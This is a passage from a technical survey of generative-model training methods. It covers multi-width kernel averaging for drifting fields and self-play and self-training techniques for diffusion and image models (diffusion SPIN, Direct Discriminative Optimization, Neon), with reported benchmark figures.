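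They fix this by averaging the fields over all widths from zero up to some maximum, giving more weight to the narrow ones. The KL divergence then falls exponentially if the data distribution is already close to the starting distribution, which is uniform on the circle or Gaussian in ordinary space. This guarantee doesn't hold for a finite set of widths, because detail much finer than the narrowest width still has almost no effect on the fields.

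In a two-dimensional test with one broad and one fine pattern and no sampling noise, averaging 12 kernel widths lowered the final divergence for the Gaussian kernel from $2.6\times10^{-3}$ to $4.6\times10^{-9}$. With 50,000 data points and small batches, averaging four widths lowered the divergence only from 0.287 to 0.179 for the Gaussian kernel and from 0.096 to 0.086 for the Laplace kernel. Averaging made almost no difference on simpler targets without such different scales. It also takes more computation per update, and the comparisons are not adjusted for this. In Deng and colleagues' ImageNet test, combining three widths gave a distance of 8.46, compared with 8.67 for the best single width.

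Stéphanovitch and Aamari also prove that the Gaussian drifting field does not follow the gradient of any smooth energy function of the model's distribution, so the usual convergence theory for gradient flows doesn't apply. CD-1 similarly lacks a fixed objective.

### Diffusion models and their own samples

Most image generators are diffusion models. Calculating their exact likelihood takes a lot of computation, so when a method needs a log-ratio reward, it estimates the ratio from denoising errors. An image's log-ratio is then roughly how much better the new model removes noise from it than the old model does.

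Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted SPIN in this way in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the preferred images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between generated images. Other image generators made those images, just as ChatGPT wrote the demonstrations in UltraChat. SPIN beat supervised fine-tuning after one iteration, and after the second it also beat methods that used the rejected images. The scores came from models that predict human preference or visual appeal, so they don't measure whether the generator matched the preferred images.

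The method assumes the same end point as SPIN for language models, and when $\lambda$ is small, training also has to stop before the loss reaches its minimum.

*Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies each image separately as real or generated, as SPACE does with text. If the model can represent the data and the likelihoods are exact, the loss in each round is lowest when the model matches the data distribution. The method lowered the Fréchet inception distance of an existing diffusion model from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10, and from 1.58 to 0.97 on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet. Each round took less than 1% as much training as the original model. A flexible model could still memorise which images are real, so each round has to stop early.

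Neon, which Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk introduced in 2025, uses no real images after the original training. It first fine-tunes a model briefly on its own samples, which makes the model worse, and then moves the weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}-w\,(\theta_{\text{self}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{self}}$ is the result of fine-tuning and $w$ sets the size of the reverse step. On 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet images, Neon improved an existing autoregressive image generator to a distance of 1.02 with 0.36% more training computation.

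If the samples came exactly from a normalised model's distribution, the gradient identity implies that the first step of this fine-tuning would average to zero, so Neon would have nothing to reverse. Neon works because practical samplers don't follow the model's distribution exactly. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that when a sampler favours likely images, self-training tends to push the model against the direction that real data would give.

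For example, suppose 60% of the images in the data have feature A and the model has learned this correctly, but the sampler raises the odds of A to the power 1.5. Then 65% of the samples have A. Fine-tuning on them raises the model's probability for A, and the reverse step lowers it. Once the model's probability is down to 57%, 60% of the samples have A, matching the data. The model has become less accurate, but its errors cancel the sampler's, as in short-run training of energy-based models.

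The procedure does not stop there on its own. If training repeated the reverse step in this example, the probability of A would keep falling until it reached 50%, where the sampler no longer changes the odds. That end point would be the same whatever the data were. Hopfield and colleagues' unlearning had the same weakness. The size of the reverse step therefore has to be chosen using an outside measure, such as the Fréchet inception distance to real images.
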